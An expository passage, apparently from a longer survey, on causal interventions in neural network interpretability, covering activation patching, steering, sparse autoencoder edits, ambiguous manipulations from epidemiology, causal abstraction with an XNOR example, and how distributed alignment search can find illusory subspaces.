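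Noising tests whether a component's clean value is necessary for a behaviour. If the behaviour disappears when that value is corrupted in a run that started out clean, the network needed it there. Denoising tests whether the clean value is sufficient to bring the behaviour back when it is restored in a run that started out corrupted. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the networks that score a language model's answers, describes noising and denoising in the same terms. It lists zero ablation as a third mode, which measures the effect of removing a component.

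The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose components A and B are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and a researcher replaces only A:

| Circuit | Noising (A = 0, B = 1) | Denoising (A = 1, B = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| y is 1 only if A and B are both 1 | y falls to 0, so A is necessary | y stays 0, so A is not sufficient |
| y is 1 if A or B is 1 | y stays 1, so A is not necessary | y rises to 1, so A is sufficient |

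Noising A or B alone in the second circuit would have no effect, but noising both would destroy the behaviour.

Researchers often report denoising results as a share of the behaviour recovered. Asiaee writes this as

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the network's score in one of the three runs. For example, the score might be how strongly the network prefers "John" to "Mary". If it is 4 on the clean input, −2 on the corrupted input and 1 after the replacement, the recovery is 3/6, or 50%. Asiaee cuts the result off at 0 and 1, which conceals replacements that overshoot the clean score or make the corrupted run worse. Full recovery also does not mean that the component does all the work. A late component may pass on the results of many earlier ones, and restoring it restores their contribution too.

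### Replacing part of a vector

Overwriting a whole component changes everything it carries. To change a latent feature, researchers usually alter only the part of the vector that lies along the feature's direction or subspace. Let P be the projection onto that subspace, meaning the matrix that keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace and discards the rest. For a single direction w of length 1, Ph is (w·h)w. Three formulas are common:

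subspace patching: h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

removing a direction: h′ = h − Ph

steering: h′ = h + αv

Take w = (0.6, 0.8) again, with the base vector (5, 2.5) and the source vector (2, 1):

| Replacement | h′ | Value along w |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 2.5) | 5 |
| Patching from the source | (3.2, 0.1) | 2 |
| Removal | (2, −1.5) | 0 |
| Steering with v = w and α = 2 | (6.2, 4.1) | 7 |

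In every row, the part of the vector at right angles to w is the same.

Subspace patching is an interchange intervention on the feature alone, and it measures whether the difference between two inputs along the feature's subspace affects the output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes it as re-expressing the activations in new coordinates, swapping some of those coordinates, and translating back. The researcher can pick the coordinates by hand or learn them, as in distributed alignment search.

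Removing a direction is a zero ablation of the feature, and zero is as arbitrary a value for a direction as it is for a neuron. A researcher can instead remove only the feature's variation around its average μ, with h′ = h − (w·h − μ)w. Geiger and colleagues observe that this kind of experiment tests whether a network uses a concept, but not how.

Steering adds a vector v to the activation h and measures how the output responds. A common choice of v is the average activation on texts that contain a concept minus the average on texts that do not. Steering changes the feature by the same amount on every input, whereas clamping, h′ = h + (c − w·h)w, sets it to the same value c on every input. Geiger and colleagues note that a successful interchange analysis implies some ability to control the network, but successful steering does not imply that an interchange intervention would work. A steering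 vector may act on a quantity that has the same value on every possible input. Swapping that quantity between inputs has no effect, but adding to it can change the output.

### Setting a sparse autoencoder unit

The approximation ĥ that a sparse autoencoder rebuilds from its unit values z differs from h by the reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ. To set unit j to the value c, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, compute e, change the entry z_j to c, decode the new list and add e back. Because the decoder is linear, these steps reduce to

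h′ = h + (c − z_j) d_j

where d_j is the unit's direction in the decoder. The error cancels out, and a unit set to the value it already has leaves the activation unchanged.

If the researcher passes on the decoder's output without adding the error e back, the edit becomes h′ = h + (c − z_j) d_j − e. Suppose h is (5, 2.5) and the autoencoder rebuilds it as (4.6, 2.8). Setting a unit to its existing value moves the activation by (−0.4, 0.3), and any change in the network's output comes from the autoencoder's inaccuracy. Adding e back avoids this, but e may also contain information about the concept, which the edit leaves in place, so zeroing a unit does not guarantee that the concept in its label is removed.

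Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, keep the error term and write the change in the activation for each of three operations:

zero ablation: −z_j d_j

mean ablation: (r_j − z_j) d_j, where r_j is a reference average

steering: ε d_j, where ε is a fixed amount

The effect of each replacement is a separate estimand. It can be approximated by multiplying the change in the activation by the local slope of the output and averaging over prompts. In the toy network from the ablation example, the slope at h = 3 is 1. The approximation predicts a drop of 1.0 for mean ablation, which is exact, and a drop of 3 for zero ablation, which is twice the true drop because the output stops falling at h = 1.5.

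Guo, Li and Chen tested such predictions on four pairs of a language model and a sparse autoencoder. Among single-unit ablations that had any effect, the slope predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91–97% of cases. A linear probe fitted to the unit's natural activations did so in only 17–35%. In one example, which they selected after the main analysis, Gemma-2-9B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Zeroing the unit ranked first by association barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Zeroing the unit ranked 23rd, a change about a quarter as large, raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

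### Which replacements are hard and which are soft

Whether a replacement is hard or soft depends on which variable is being considered. Subspace patching is a hard intervention on the feature, whose value it fixes, but a soft intervention on the whole vector, because the rest of the vector still depends on the current input.

| Replacement | For the whole vector h | For the feature |
|---|---|---|
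| Zero, mean or optimal ablation of h | Hard | Hard |
| Resampling or interchange of h | Hard, once the researcher has chosen the other input | Hard, on the same condition |
| Subspace patching, removal or clamping of a direction | Soft | Hard |
| Steering | Soft | Soft |
| Setting an autoencoder unit | Soft | Hard only for the entry passed to the decoder |

The last row has a qualification because the units' directions overlap. If the researcher runs the encoder on the edited activation, unit j may not equal c, and other units may have changed too. Geiger and colleagues add that an autoencoder is an exact change of coordinates only if its reconstruction error is zero, which never happens in practice.

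The classification determines how an analyst may redraw the causal graph. A hard intervention on h removes all the arrows into h, while subspace patching removes only the arrows into the feature, so the input can still affect the output through the rest of the vector. Geiger and colleagues argue that ordinary hard and soft interventions are a poor fit for a feature spread over many neurons because they replace a variable's equation outright. They define a broader class, called interventionals, which build the new equation from the old one. Steering is a simple case, which adds αv to the old equation.

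Matching sources to bases also changes the classification of the intervention. For one pair of inputs, the replacement is a constant. But if the researcher always picks a source that resembles the base, the new value still depends on the base input across many pairs, so the intervention is soft at the population level. Li and Janson call this a partial ablation because the replacement may still contain useful information about the input.

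### Comparing methods of intervention

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues compared several methods of making a language model mention a given topic. The methods included sparse autoencoders, linear probes, steering vectors and two "lenses", which translate activations into scores for words in the vocabulary. The researchers tested four models on 210 open-ended prompts and ten topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco. An intervention succeeded if the topic appeared in the next 30 tokens, and another language model rated the text's coherence. To compare interventions of equal strength, the researchers measured how far each one moved the activation relative to the activation's length.

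The two lenses did best among these methods, succeeding about 50% and 60% of the time with coherence within one point of the unaltered model's average. Asking the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the interventions. The probes had classified their training and test texts with 100% accuracy, yet their directions steered poorly, which Bhalla and colleagues attribute to spurious correlations in the training texts. They attribute the autoencoders' weak results mainly to wrong labels, such as a unit labelled as referring to coffee that sometimes responded to beans. But they also passed on the decoder's output without adding back the reconstruction error, so even the smallest autoencoder edit moved the activation some distance. Their autoencoder results therefore reflect the labels and the reconstruction as well as the effect of the units.

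*AxBench* (2025), a larger benchmark for steering, also found that prompting and other simple baselines worked better than sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen returned to the benchmark with Gemma-2-9b-it and kept the error term. They labelled units by matching them to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, and chose a steering strength for each unit separately. A language model rated the responses to 20 instructions per unit for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. With labels from several forums, the autoencoders came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a network's weights, but remained behind prompting. A control group of 100 random units with their existing labels scored about as low as the autoencoders had in the original benchmark, so much of the earlier failure probably came from the labels and the choice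 of units.

Comparisons like these also depend on how researchers match the strength of the edits. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) transferred a fixed group of 12 autoencoder units between sentences in Llama-3.1-8B to test whether the model's preference between "is" and "are" would follow. They ran the transfers with the encoder's own unit values and again with values from a different fitting method, using the same decoder. With the encoder's values, the preference followed the source sentence on 175 of 304 inputs. When they scaled the alternative edits to the same total length as the encoder's, 11 of those transfers failed and one new transfer succeeded. When they instead scaled the edits to shift the model's next-token probabilities by the same overall amount, all 304 outcomes matched the encoder's.

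The second kind of scaling, which matches the shift in probabilities, uses the model's output on the same inputs used for evaluation, so some of the agreement is built in. It also wasn't the best method everywhere. On 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself" in Gemma-2-2B, equalising the length of the edit separately at each token came closest to the encoder's result. Its average gap was 0.012, compared with 0.047 for matching the shift in probabilities and 0.085 for matching total length.

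## When does "set this feature to this value" describe a single intervention?

If a researcher writes a specific vector into a network, the weights and the input determine the output. But setting a feature to a value may leave the output largely undetermined, because many vectors give the feature that value. Epidemiologists had the same problem with variables such as obesity and total cholesterol, and their arguments apply to features almost unchanged.

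### Causes that nobody can manipulate

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that a cause must be something that could, in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. He and his colleague Donald Rubin used the motto "no causation without manipulation". Holland gave the example of a student who does well in an exam. Coaching from her teacher can be a cause of the result, because she could have gone without it. On this view, her sex cannot be a cause, because it is an attribute that an experimenter could not assign to her. It is unclear whether her studying can be a cause, because an experimenter could prevent her from studying, but that is different from her choosing not to.

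In 2008 the epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman raised a related objection to research on obesity, which Pearl quotes in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018). They argued that studies of mortality and body mass index (weight divided by height squared) do not specify which interventions on the index they compare, and that different ways of changing it may lead to different death rates even if they bring a person to the same value. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, a 2017 commentary, gives a reason to expect this, which is that losing weight from the waist seems to affect the heart differently than losing it from the hips. The objection is now standard teaching. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* (2024) uses "weight loss" as its example of a vague treatment, since people lose weight through exercise, diet, depression, cancer and amputation.

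Pearl replies that do(obesity = x) has a meaning of its own. It describes a minimal, hypothetical intervention that sets obesity to x and leaves everything else alone, including the bodily processes that respond to obesity. The effect of a particular diet is a separate quantity, which can also be defined. Pearl compares obesity to air pressure. Nobody can change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, temperature or amount, yet people sensibly talk about the effect of air pressure on the size of a balloon. Such effects are also useful to know. Someone who knew that obesity itself did no harm could turn down a drug that only reduces obesity, even if other ways of losing weight would improve their health.

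In *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) object that what people can manipulate changes over time. Researchers considered high cholesterol a cause of cardiovascular disease long before statins gave doctors an effective way to lower it. It would be odd if cholesterol had become a cause only when the drugs arrived.

The dispute conflates two requirements, that an intervention be feasible and that it be fully specified. Feasibility is hardly an issue in a neural network, where a researcher can write any numbers into any layer. Specification is an issue, but the two sides are closer on it than their tone suggests. Pearl accepts that body mass index is a coarse proxy and that a proper description of obesity would be a vector of many factors. Pearl defends the effect of setting that whole vector. For partly specified actions, such as "paint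 the wall red or blue", Pearl says the theory gives a range of values, and a single value only with additional assumptions.

VanderWeele (2018) offers a test that both sides could use. A hypothetical intervention is well defined if the value set, the state of the rest of the universe and the laws of nature together entail the outcome, or at least its probability distribution. In a network, the weights take the place of the laws, and the input and other activations take the place of the rest of the universe. A complete activation vector passes this test, but a feature value passes only if the details it leaves out don't affect the output.

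### Total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, work through a case in which the details do matter. They call a manipulation of total cholesterol ambiguous because a stated total does not fix its two parts, HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which promotes it. Their two hypothetical examples have these probabilities of heart disease:

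| HDL | LDL | Total | Heart disease, example 1 | Heart disease, example 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% | 10% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% | 30% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% | 30% |
| High | High | High | 30% | 80% |

In the first example, setting the total to "medium" gives a risk of either 10% or 80%, depending on the method. The risk in the whole population is 48%, so the same instruction could greatly reduce heart disease or greatly increase it. People who naturally have a medium total have a risk of 61%, which is a mixture of the two groups, not the effect of either manipulation.

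In the second example, heart disease depends only on the total, so setting the total to "medium" gives a risk of 30% either way. The ambiguity is harmless for heart disease, but Spirtes and Scheines include another disease, which 90% of people with high HDL have, compared with 20% of people with low HDL. For that disease, setting the total to "medium" is as ambiguous as before. So whether a manipulation has a definite effect depends on the outcome as well as the variable.

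A randomised trial would not expose the problem. In the first example, if the drug happened to lower HDL and raise LDL, researchers would measure a risk of 80%, and the results would not show that a different drug could have produced 10%. Spirtes and Scheines consider a single number misleading here. They would rather report the whole range, put probabilities on the possible combinations of HDL and LDL, or answer "can't tell".

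Observational data can sometimes show that setting the total has the same effect as observing it, even after allowing for possible ambiguity. In the second example, an analyst can conclude this from patterns of independence among the measured variables that are absent from the first example. The conclusion relies on a weaker form of the faithfulness assumption. Ordinary faithfulness rules out the second example because the two medium rows have exactly the same risk, a coincidence of the numbers that the graph does not require.

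### Woodward's conditions

Even a precisely specified action may fail to isolate the effect of its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with a drug that does nothing. An experimenter freely decides which patients take it, and those patients recover faster because receiving treatment has a placebo effect. Taking the drug is therefore correlated with recovery, but the experimenter's action affected recovery by a route other than the drug.

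In 2003 the philosopher James Woodward, partly in joint work with Christopher Hitchcock, set out conditions that exclude such cases. As the entry presents them, an action I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if:

- I alone determines the value of X, so that the earlier causes of X lose their influence;
- I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X;
- no cause of I affects Y by a route that bypasses X;
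- I leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y.

The placebo violates the condition against routes that bypass X. Overwriting a whole activation vector with a constant chosen in advance satisfies all four conditions. Choosing each source input to match the base input violates the condition on the causes of I, because the base input then influences the new value and also affects the output through the skip connections.

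Features raise a harder problem, because a feature is not separate from the activations that define it. If a feature is the sum of two activations, for example, changing the sum requires changing at least one of them. If the activations also count as causes of the output, no edit to the sum can leave the other causes unchanged, so the sum has no interventions in Woodward's sense. An analyst can avoid this by replacing the two activations with their sum in the causal model. But the causal model then omits how the sum is divided between them, which may affect what the network does.

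The entry also defines a claim of the form "if an intervention set X to x, then Y would be y" as true only if every such intervention, within the circumstances the model covers, would lead to y. Suppose that Y is 3 if and only if X is 1.5, and that X is in fact 1.5. On some philosophical accounts, "if X were between 1 and 3, Y would be 3" is true, because X is already in that range. On the interventionist reading it is false, because setting X to 2 would also put it in that range, and Y would not be 3.

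### One feature value, many activation vectors

Consider a layer with two activations, h₁ and h₂. The feature is their sum, and the output weights them differently:

z = h₁ + h₂

y = 2h₁ − h₂

Three of the vectors for which z is 2 are:

| Realisation (h₁, h₂) | z | y |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |

These are three different interventions, each with a definite effect, and "do(z = 2)" names all of them. On the interventionist reading, "if z were set to 2, y would be 4" is false, and so are the versions with 1 or −2 in place of 4. With z held at 2, y equals 3h₁ − 2, so a suitable choice of h₁ can produce any output.

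Pearl's defence of treating obesity as a cause applies to setting the whole vector, as in do(h = (2, 0)). It does not extend to do(z = 2), because z relates to that vector roughly as body mass index relates to obesity.

The choice of realisation makes no difference under abstract invariance, the condition that Xia and Bareinboim discuss, which here means that the output depends on the vector only through the feature. Write r for everything else that affects the output, such as what the skip connections carry, and f for the function that computes the output. The condition is:

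f(h, r) = f(h′, r) whenever z(h) = z(h′), for every r

If the output in the example were y = 3h₁ + 3h₂, it would always equal 3z, so do(z = 2) would give 6 for every realisation. When the feature and the output are both weighted sums of the activations, the condition holds only if their weights are proportional. There is little reason to expect a trained network to satisfy this exactly for a feature that someone has picked out. A network may also satisfy the condition for one output and violate it for another, as with the two diseases.

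A researcher can remove the ambiguity by restricting which vectors may be used to set z, though the resulting claim covers only those vectors. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are always equal on ordinary inputs. Then (1, 1) is the only vector with z = 2 that the network produces on those inputs, so the instruction "set z to 2 using a vector that the network produces" gives y = 1.

### How standard edits choose a vector

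In practice, when researchers set z to 2, the formula they use for the replacement always determines which vector they get.

If experimenters copy the whole activation vector from a source input, the result depends on which source they choose. Two sources with activations (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have z = 2, but patching from one gives y = 4 and patching from the other gives y = −2. Averaging over many sources gives a single number, but that number depends on how often each realisation occurs, as does the average over the two cheap insurance plans.

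If they move the activation along a fixed direction, the direction decides. Take a base vector of (3, 1), for which z is 4 and y is 5, and lower z to 2 in three ways:

| Direction of the edit | What stays fixed | New vector | z | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | Everything | (3, 1) | 4 | 5 |
| (1, 1) | h₁ − h₂ | (2, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | h₂ | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | h₁ | (3, −1) | 2 | 7 |

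The same change in z lowers the output by 1, lowers it by 4 or raises it by 2. An experimenter who always used the direction (1, 1) would find that y rises by 1/2 for each unit of z, on every base input. One who always used (1, 0) would just as consistently find a rise of 2, and one who always used (0, 1) would find a fall of 1. Consistency across inputs is therefore no evidence that a feature has a single effect.

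Subspace patching and clamping both use the direction (1, 1) here, because they move the activation along the feature's own direction. A steering vector computed from the difference between two sets of texts may point in a different direction, and then it changes z along with whatever else distinguishes the texts. For a sparse autoencoder unit, the decoder's direction need not match the one the encoder uses to compute the unit's value, so moving the activation along the decoder's direction is another way to carry out the intervention.

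Which edit changes the vector least depends on the units of the activations. This is a problem for one argument for (1, 1), which is that it makes the smallest possible change to the vector, much as Pearl's do-operator makes a minimal change to the world. Suppose another network has a first activation k₁ that is always twice h₁, and half the outgoing weight to compensate, so that it computes the same output from every input. The feature is now z = k₁/2 + h₂, and the smallest edit that lowers it from 4 to 2 takes the vector from (3, 1) to (2.6, −0.6) in the original units. The output rises to 5.8, whereas the smallest edit in the first network lowered it to 4.

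### Overlapping directions

Choosing an edit becomes harder when a researcher cares about several features at once. Suppose feature A is the value along (1, 0) and feature B the value along (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises A by 1, as intended, but also raises B by 0.6, because the directions are not at right angles. If B affects the output, the edit also affects the output through B, bypassing A.

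Adding (1, −0.75) instead raises A by 1 and leaves B unchanged, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. Both edits set A to the same value, so both carry out the same instruction, but they can have different effects.

With a third feature C along (0, 1), the second edit no longer isolates A either, because it lowers C by 0.75. No edit can now isolate A, because it would have to be at right angles to the directions of both B and C, and in a plane only the zero vector is. The same holds in any number of dimensions if the directions of the other features span the whole space. Sparse autoencoders often have many more units than the activation vector has dimensions. If all the units count as variables, an experimenter should expect every edit to change several of them and must decide which changes matter.

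### Translating between a network and a simpler model

Causal abstraction makes this question precise. It interprets do(z = 2) relative to a simpler model that contains z as a variable, and tests whether interventions on the network match interventions on that model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal abstraction to define what it takes for a network, or a brain, to carry out a particular algorithm.

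Call the network L, for low level, and the simpler model H, for high level. Two maps connect them. The map τ translates states: given the values of the network's variables, it returns values of the simpler model's variables. The map ω translates interventions: given an intervention i on the network, it returns an intervention on the simpler model. Both maps may be partial, so some states and interventions may have no translation, but together the translations must cover every state of H and every permitted intervention on it. Run(L) is the full set of values that L produces when it runs, and Lᵢ is L after intervention i. The pair (τ, ω) is an exact transformation if

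τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω translates. (Geiger and colleagues leave out one further technical condition, on the ordering of interventions.) An analyst can edit the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the edit first and run the simpler model, and must get the same answer both ways.

Now let the simpler model H have an arrow from z to y, and let ω translate both "set h to (2, 0)" and "set h to (0, 2)" as do(z = 2). H gives one value of y under do(z = 2), but the network gives y = 4 under the first edit and y = −2 under the second. If τ leaves y unchanged, no equation for y in H can match both values, so the feature's ambiguity makes the condition fail.

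There are two ways to repair the model. The analyst can make ω partial, for example by translating only edits with h₁ = h₂. Then do(z = 2) corresponds to (1, 1) alone, and the equation y = z/2 is exact. Or the analyst can keep all the edits and give H a second variable for what z leaves out, such as u = h₁ − h₂. The output is then

y = z/2 + 3u/2

and do(z = 2) means changing z with u held fixed. Since z and u together determine h₁ and h₂, this loses no information. Geiger and colleagues call such an invertible change of variables a translation.

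A constructive abstraction is the special case in which each variable X of the simpler model H has its own group of network variables, Π_X. A map π_X computes the value of X from the activations in Π_X. The groups do not overlap, and some network variables may belong to none of them. The permitted interventions overwrite whole groups with constants. The maps π_X determine τ and ω, and if the resulting pair is an exact transformation, H is a constructive abstraction of L.

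### The XNOR network

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Participants see two pairs of objects and judge whether both pairs have the same internal relation, which is either "same" or "different". The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither.

A small circuit solves a version with four binary inputs. It uses XNOR, the function that returns 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise:

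B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)

B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄)

C = XNOR(B₁, B₂)

The network that implements the circuit has two hidden layers and uses the function ReLU(n) = max(0, n). Its first hidden layer has two units for each pair of inputs:

g₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), g₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

g₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), g₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If the first pair matches, g₁ and g₂ are both 0. If it doesn't, one of them is 1. Write p for g₁ + g₂ and q for g₃ + g₄, so that p is 1 if the first pair differs and q is 1 if the second pair differs. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output adds the first two and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

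y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

An output of 0 stands for C = 1, and anything above 0 stands for C = 0.

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The network gives the right answer in every case, but a network that worked differently might too. Showing that the circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network also requires matching the internal variables. Geiger and colleagues assign g₁ and g₂ to B₁, which is 1 if the two units are equal. They assign g₃ and g₄ to B₂ in the same way. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

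In the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second does not, so the circuit has B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0. Setting B₁ to 0 makes B₁ and B₂ equal, which changes C to 1. In the network, an experimenter can set B₁ to 0 by writing either (1, 0) or (0, 1) into g₁ and g₂. Both vectors give p = 1, and with q = 1 the output is 0, which translates to C = 1, as in the circuit. It makes no difference which vector the experimenter uses, because the later layers depend on g₁ and g₂ only through their sum.

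The vector (1, 1) has equal entries, so the map would translate it as B₁ = 1, but it makes p equal to 2. If the second pair matches, y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so the network outputs C = 0 where the circuit gives C = 1. If the second pair differs, the network outputs C = 1 where the circuit gives C = 0. No input produces (1, 1), since x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ cannot both be positive. The abstraction therefore holds only if the map leaves this vector untranslated. Geiger and colleagues note that the definition guarantees a translation for every interchange intervention, whose values come from real inputs, but not for every vector that an experimenter could write.

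It also matters that interventions overwrite the whole group. Writing 1 into g₁ alone would give (1, 0) on inputs where the first pair matches, which sets B₁ to 0. On inputs with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, where g₂ is already 1, the same edit would give (1, 1), which can't be translated.

### Choosing the variables

The rules of the do-calculus apply to whatever variables the analyst supplies as nodes in a causal graph. Some researchers conclude that the choice of variables comes before causal inference and that causal inference cannot validate it. Different choices lead to different sets of possible models, and a result obtained with one set of variables does not show whether another set would have been better. The cholesterol trial, for example, would give a precise estimate for total cholesterol without any sign that the total was the wrong thing to measure. On this view, the decision to treat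 a direction in a network as "truthfulness" rests on human judgement, which more precise interventions will not replace. Whether a feature deserves its label is a separate question from whether setting it has a single effect.

The argument is right that no experiment certifies a choice of variables, but experiments can refute one. If two realisations of z = 2 give different outputs, then z alone does not determine the effect, whatever anyone thinks z means. The XNOR network allows a finer test. Suppose a second researcher defines B₁ as 1 if g₁ + g₂ = 0, where Geiger and colleagues test whether g₁ = g₂. The two definitions agree on every input, so no amount of ordinary data separates them. Writing in (1, 1) does. Under the second definition this vector has B₁ = 0, and the circuit then predicts the network's answer correctly for both kinds of second pair. The test for equality fails as a general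 definition and survives only with (1, 1) excluded. (The sum has limits as well. With g₁ and g₂ at 200 and 0 and a mismatched second pair, the network gives the wrong answer under either definition.)

Interventions have also ruled out candidate variables in trained networks. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers studied a network that had learned the task with the two pairs and could not match the circuit's variables to groups of neurons. The variables did match after the researchers rotated the coordinates of a hidden layer, which is a translation, and then grouped the new coordinates. The failure with groups of neurons shows that not every set of variables can pass the test.

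How much such a test rules out depends on which translations it permits. Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit in which D₁ compares the first pair, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. Overwriting D₁ does not change the output. But if an analyst defines B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 whenever D₁ and D₂ are equal, the new variables obey the equations of the XNOR circuit exactly. Setting B₁ to 1 now means fixing D₁ at 1 and also rewriting D₂ so that it compares only the second pair. Geiger and colleagues ask whether anyone would want to say this circuit carries out the XNOR algorithm. Under their definition, the answer depends on which class of translations is permitted, and the analyst has to justify that class on other grounds. The issue becomes pressing when researchers use a learned alignment map instead of choosing one by hand.

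Suppose a network matches the XNOR circuit except on one pair of inputs, which it wrongly treats as equal. Strictly, it implements a more complicated circuit that includes this exception. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler circuit may still be the better explanation, because it may predict more and because it lets us describe the exception as an error. An analyst who prefers the simpler circuit is weighing simplicity against accuracy, and the interventions measure only accuracy.

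Finally, two sets of variables can both be exact and still disagree about the effect of a feature. In the example with two activations, one analyst describes the layer by z and u = h₁ − h₂, and another by z and h₂:

y = z/2 + 3u/2

y = 2z − 3h₂

Both equations correctly predict the output for every vector anyone could write into the layer, so another experiment could not distinguish them. Yet the first analyst reports that raising z by 1 raises the output by 1/2, and the second reports that it raises the output by 2. They differ over what to hold fixed while z changes, which "set z to 2" does not specify.

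## Can a feature pass the intervention test although the network does not use it?

It can. Geiger and colleagues chose the variables of the XNOR network by hand, but in a trained network, researchers usually search for variables by computer and keep whichever coordinates make the interventions turn out as predicted. Some of those coordinates may play no part in the network's ordinary behavior. With a flexible enough search, researchers have even matched algorithms to untrained networks.

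### Distributed alignment search

The standard search method is distributed alignment search, or DAS. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe its steps:

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, such as the XNOR circuit with its intermediate variables B₁ and B₂.
2. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many coordinates each variable gets.
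3. An alignment map φ re-expresses the layer's activation vector in new coordinates. In standard DAS this map is a rotation, which starts out random.
4. The program carries out an interchange intervention in the new coordinates. It copies only the variable's coordinates from the source to the base and converts the result back with φ⁻¹.
5. The program makes the same swap in the algorithm and takes the algorithm's answer as the target.
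6. Gradient descent adjusts φ to make the network give the target more often. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss, summed over many pairs of inputs:

loss = −Σ log p(target | base input, swap)

In the XNOR circuit, for example, setting B₁ to 0 on the input (1, 1, 0, 1) changes the answer from "no" to "yes". The source (1, 0, 1, 1) supplies that 0 because its first pair does not match. Training therefore favours coordinates that make the network answer "yes" when their values are swapped in from this source.

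After training, the researcher repeats the swaps on pairs of inputs that the search did not use. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these pairs on which the network gives the algorithm's answer. If it gives that answer on 940 of 1,000 pairs, the IIA is 94%. With two equally common answers, random guessing would give an IIA of about 50%.

A swap can produce the right output without passing through anything the network normally uses. DAS compares only outputs, so a low loss is not sufficient evidence that the network implements the algorithm, although researchers treat it as sufficient.

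### A path that ordinary inputs leave idle

A patch along a direction changes the output as intended only if the base and the source differ along that direction and the later layers respond to it. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that a direction can get these two properties from two unrelated parts. The first part, which they call causally disconnected, differs between inputs but has no effect on the later layers. The second, which they call dormant, would affect the later layers but hardly varies on ordinary inputs.

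A small network shows the geometry. The input x is 1 or −1, and a layer computes h₁ = x and h₂ = 0. The output is y = x + 2h₂, where x arrives through a skip connection. On ordinary runs y equals x, and the layer contributes nothing. Now take a base with x = −1 and a source with x = 1:

| Part copied from the source | New (h₁, h₂) | y |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| h₁ | (1, 0) | −1 |
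| h₂ | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| The component along (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| The whole vector | (1, 0) | −1 |

Patching along (1, 1) makes the network give the source's answer. This also works with base and source exchanged, so the hypothesis that the layer passes x on along this direction has an IIA of 100%. The patch turns a difference in h₁, which does not affect the output, into a change in h₂, which is constant without intervention. Copying the source's whole vector transfers all the information the layer has about the source, but does not change the output.

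Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. Earlier research had traced how this network avoids repeating a name. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal into the residual stream about whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction carrying this signal in two places, the hidden activations of the layer-8 feed-forward block and the residual stream after that layer. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names:

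| Patched at the last token | Shift in preference between the names | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block, all hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward block, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that the block's output weights ignore | 0% | 0.0% |
| The rest of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
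| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the direction in the feed-forward block rarely flipped a prediction, but it shifted the preference a good deal. Patching the whole block has no such effect, and most of the direction's effect disappears without the part that the output weights ignore. A researcher who saw only the shift in preference might still have concluded that the block carries part of the signal. The evidence for the residual stream is much better. Patching the whole vector also works there, and Makelov and colleagues flipped 45.1% of predictions with a direction they computed from the later heads' attention scores, without using DAS.

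The illusion is also relevant to editing facts in language models. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction amounts to a small change in the block's weights. Such a change can make a model output a different fact by activating a dormant path, whether or not those weights stored the original fact. This may explain why other researchers were able to edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

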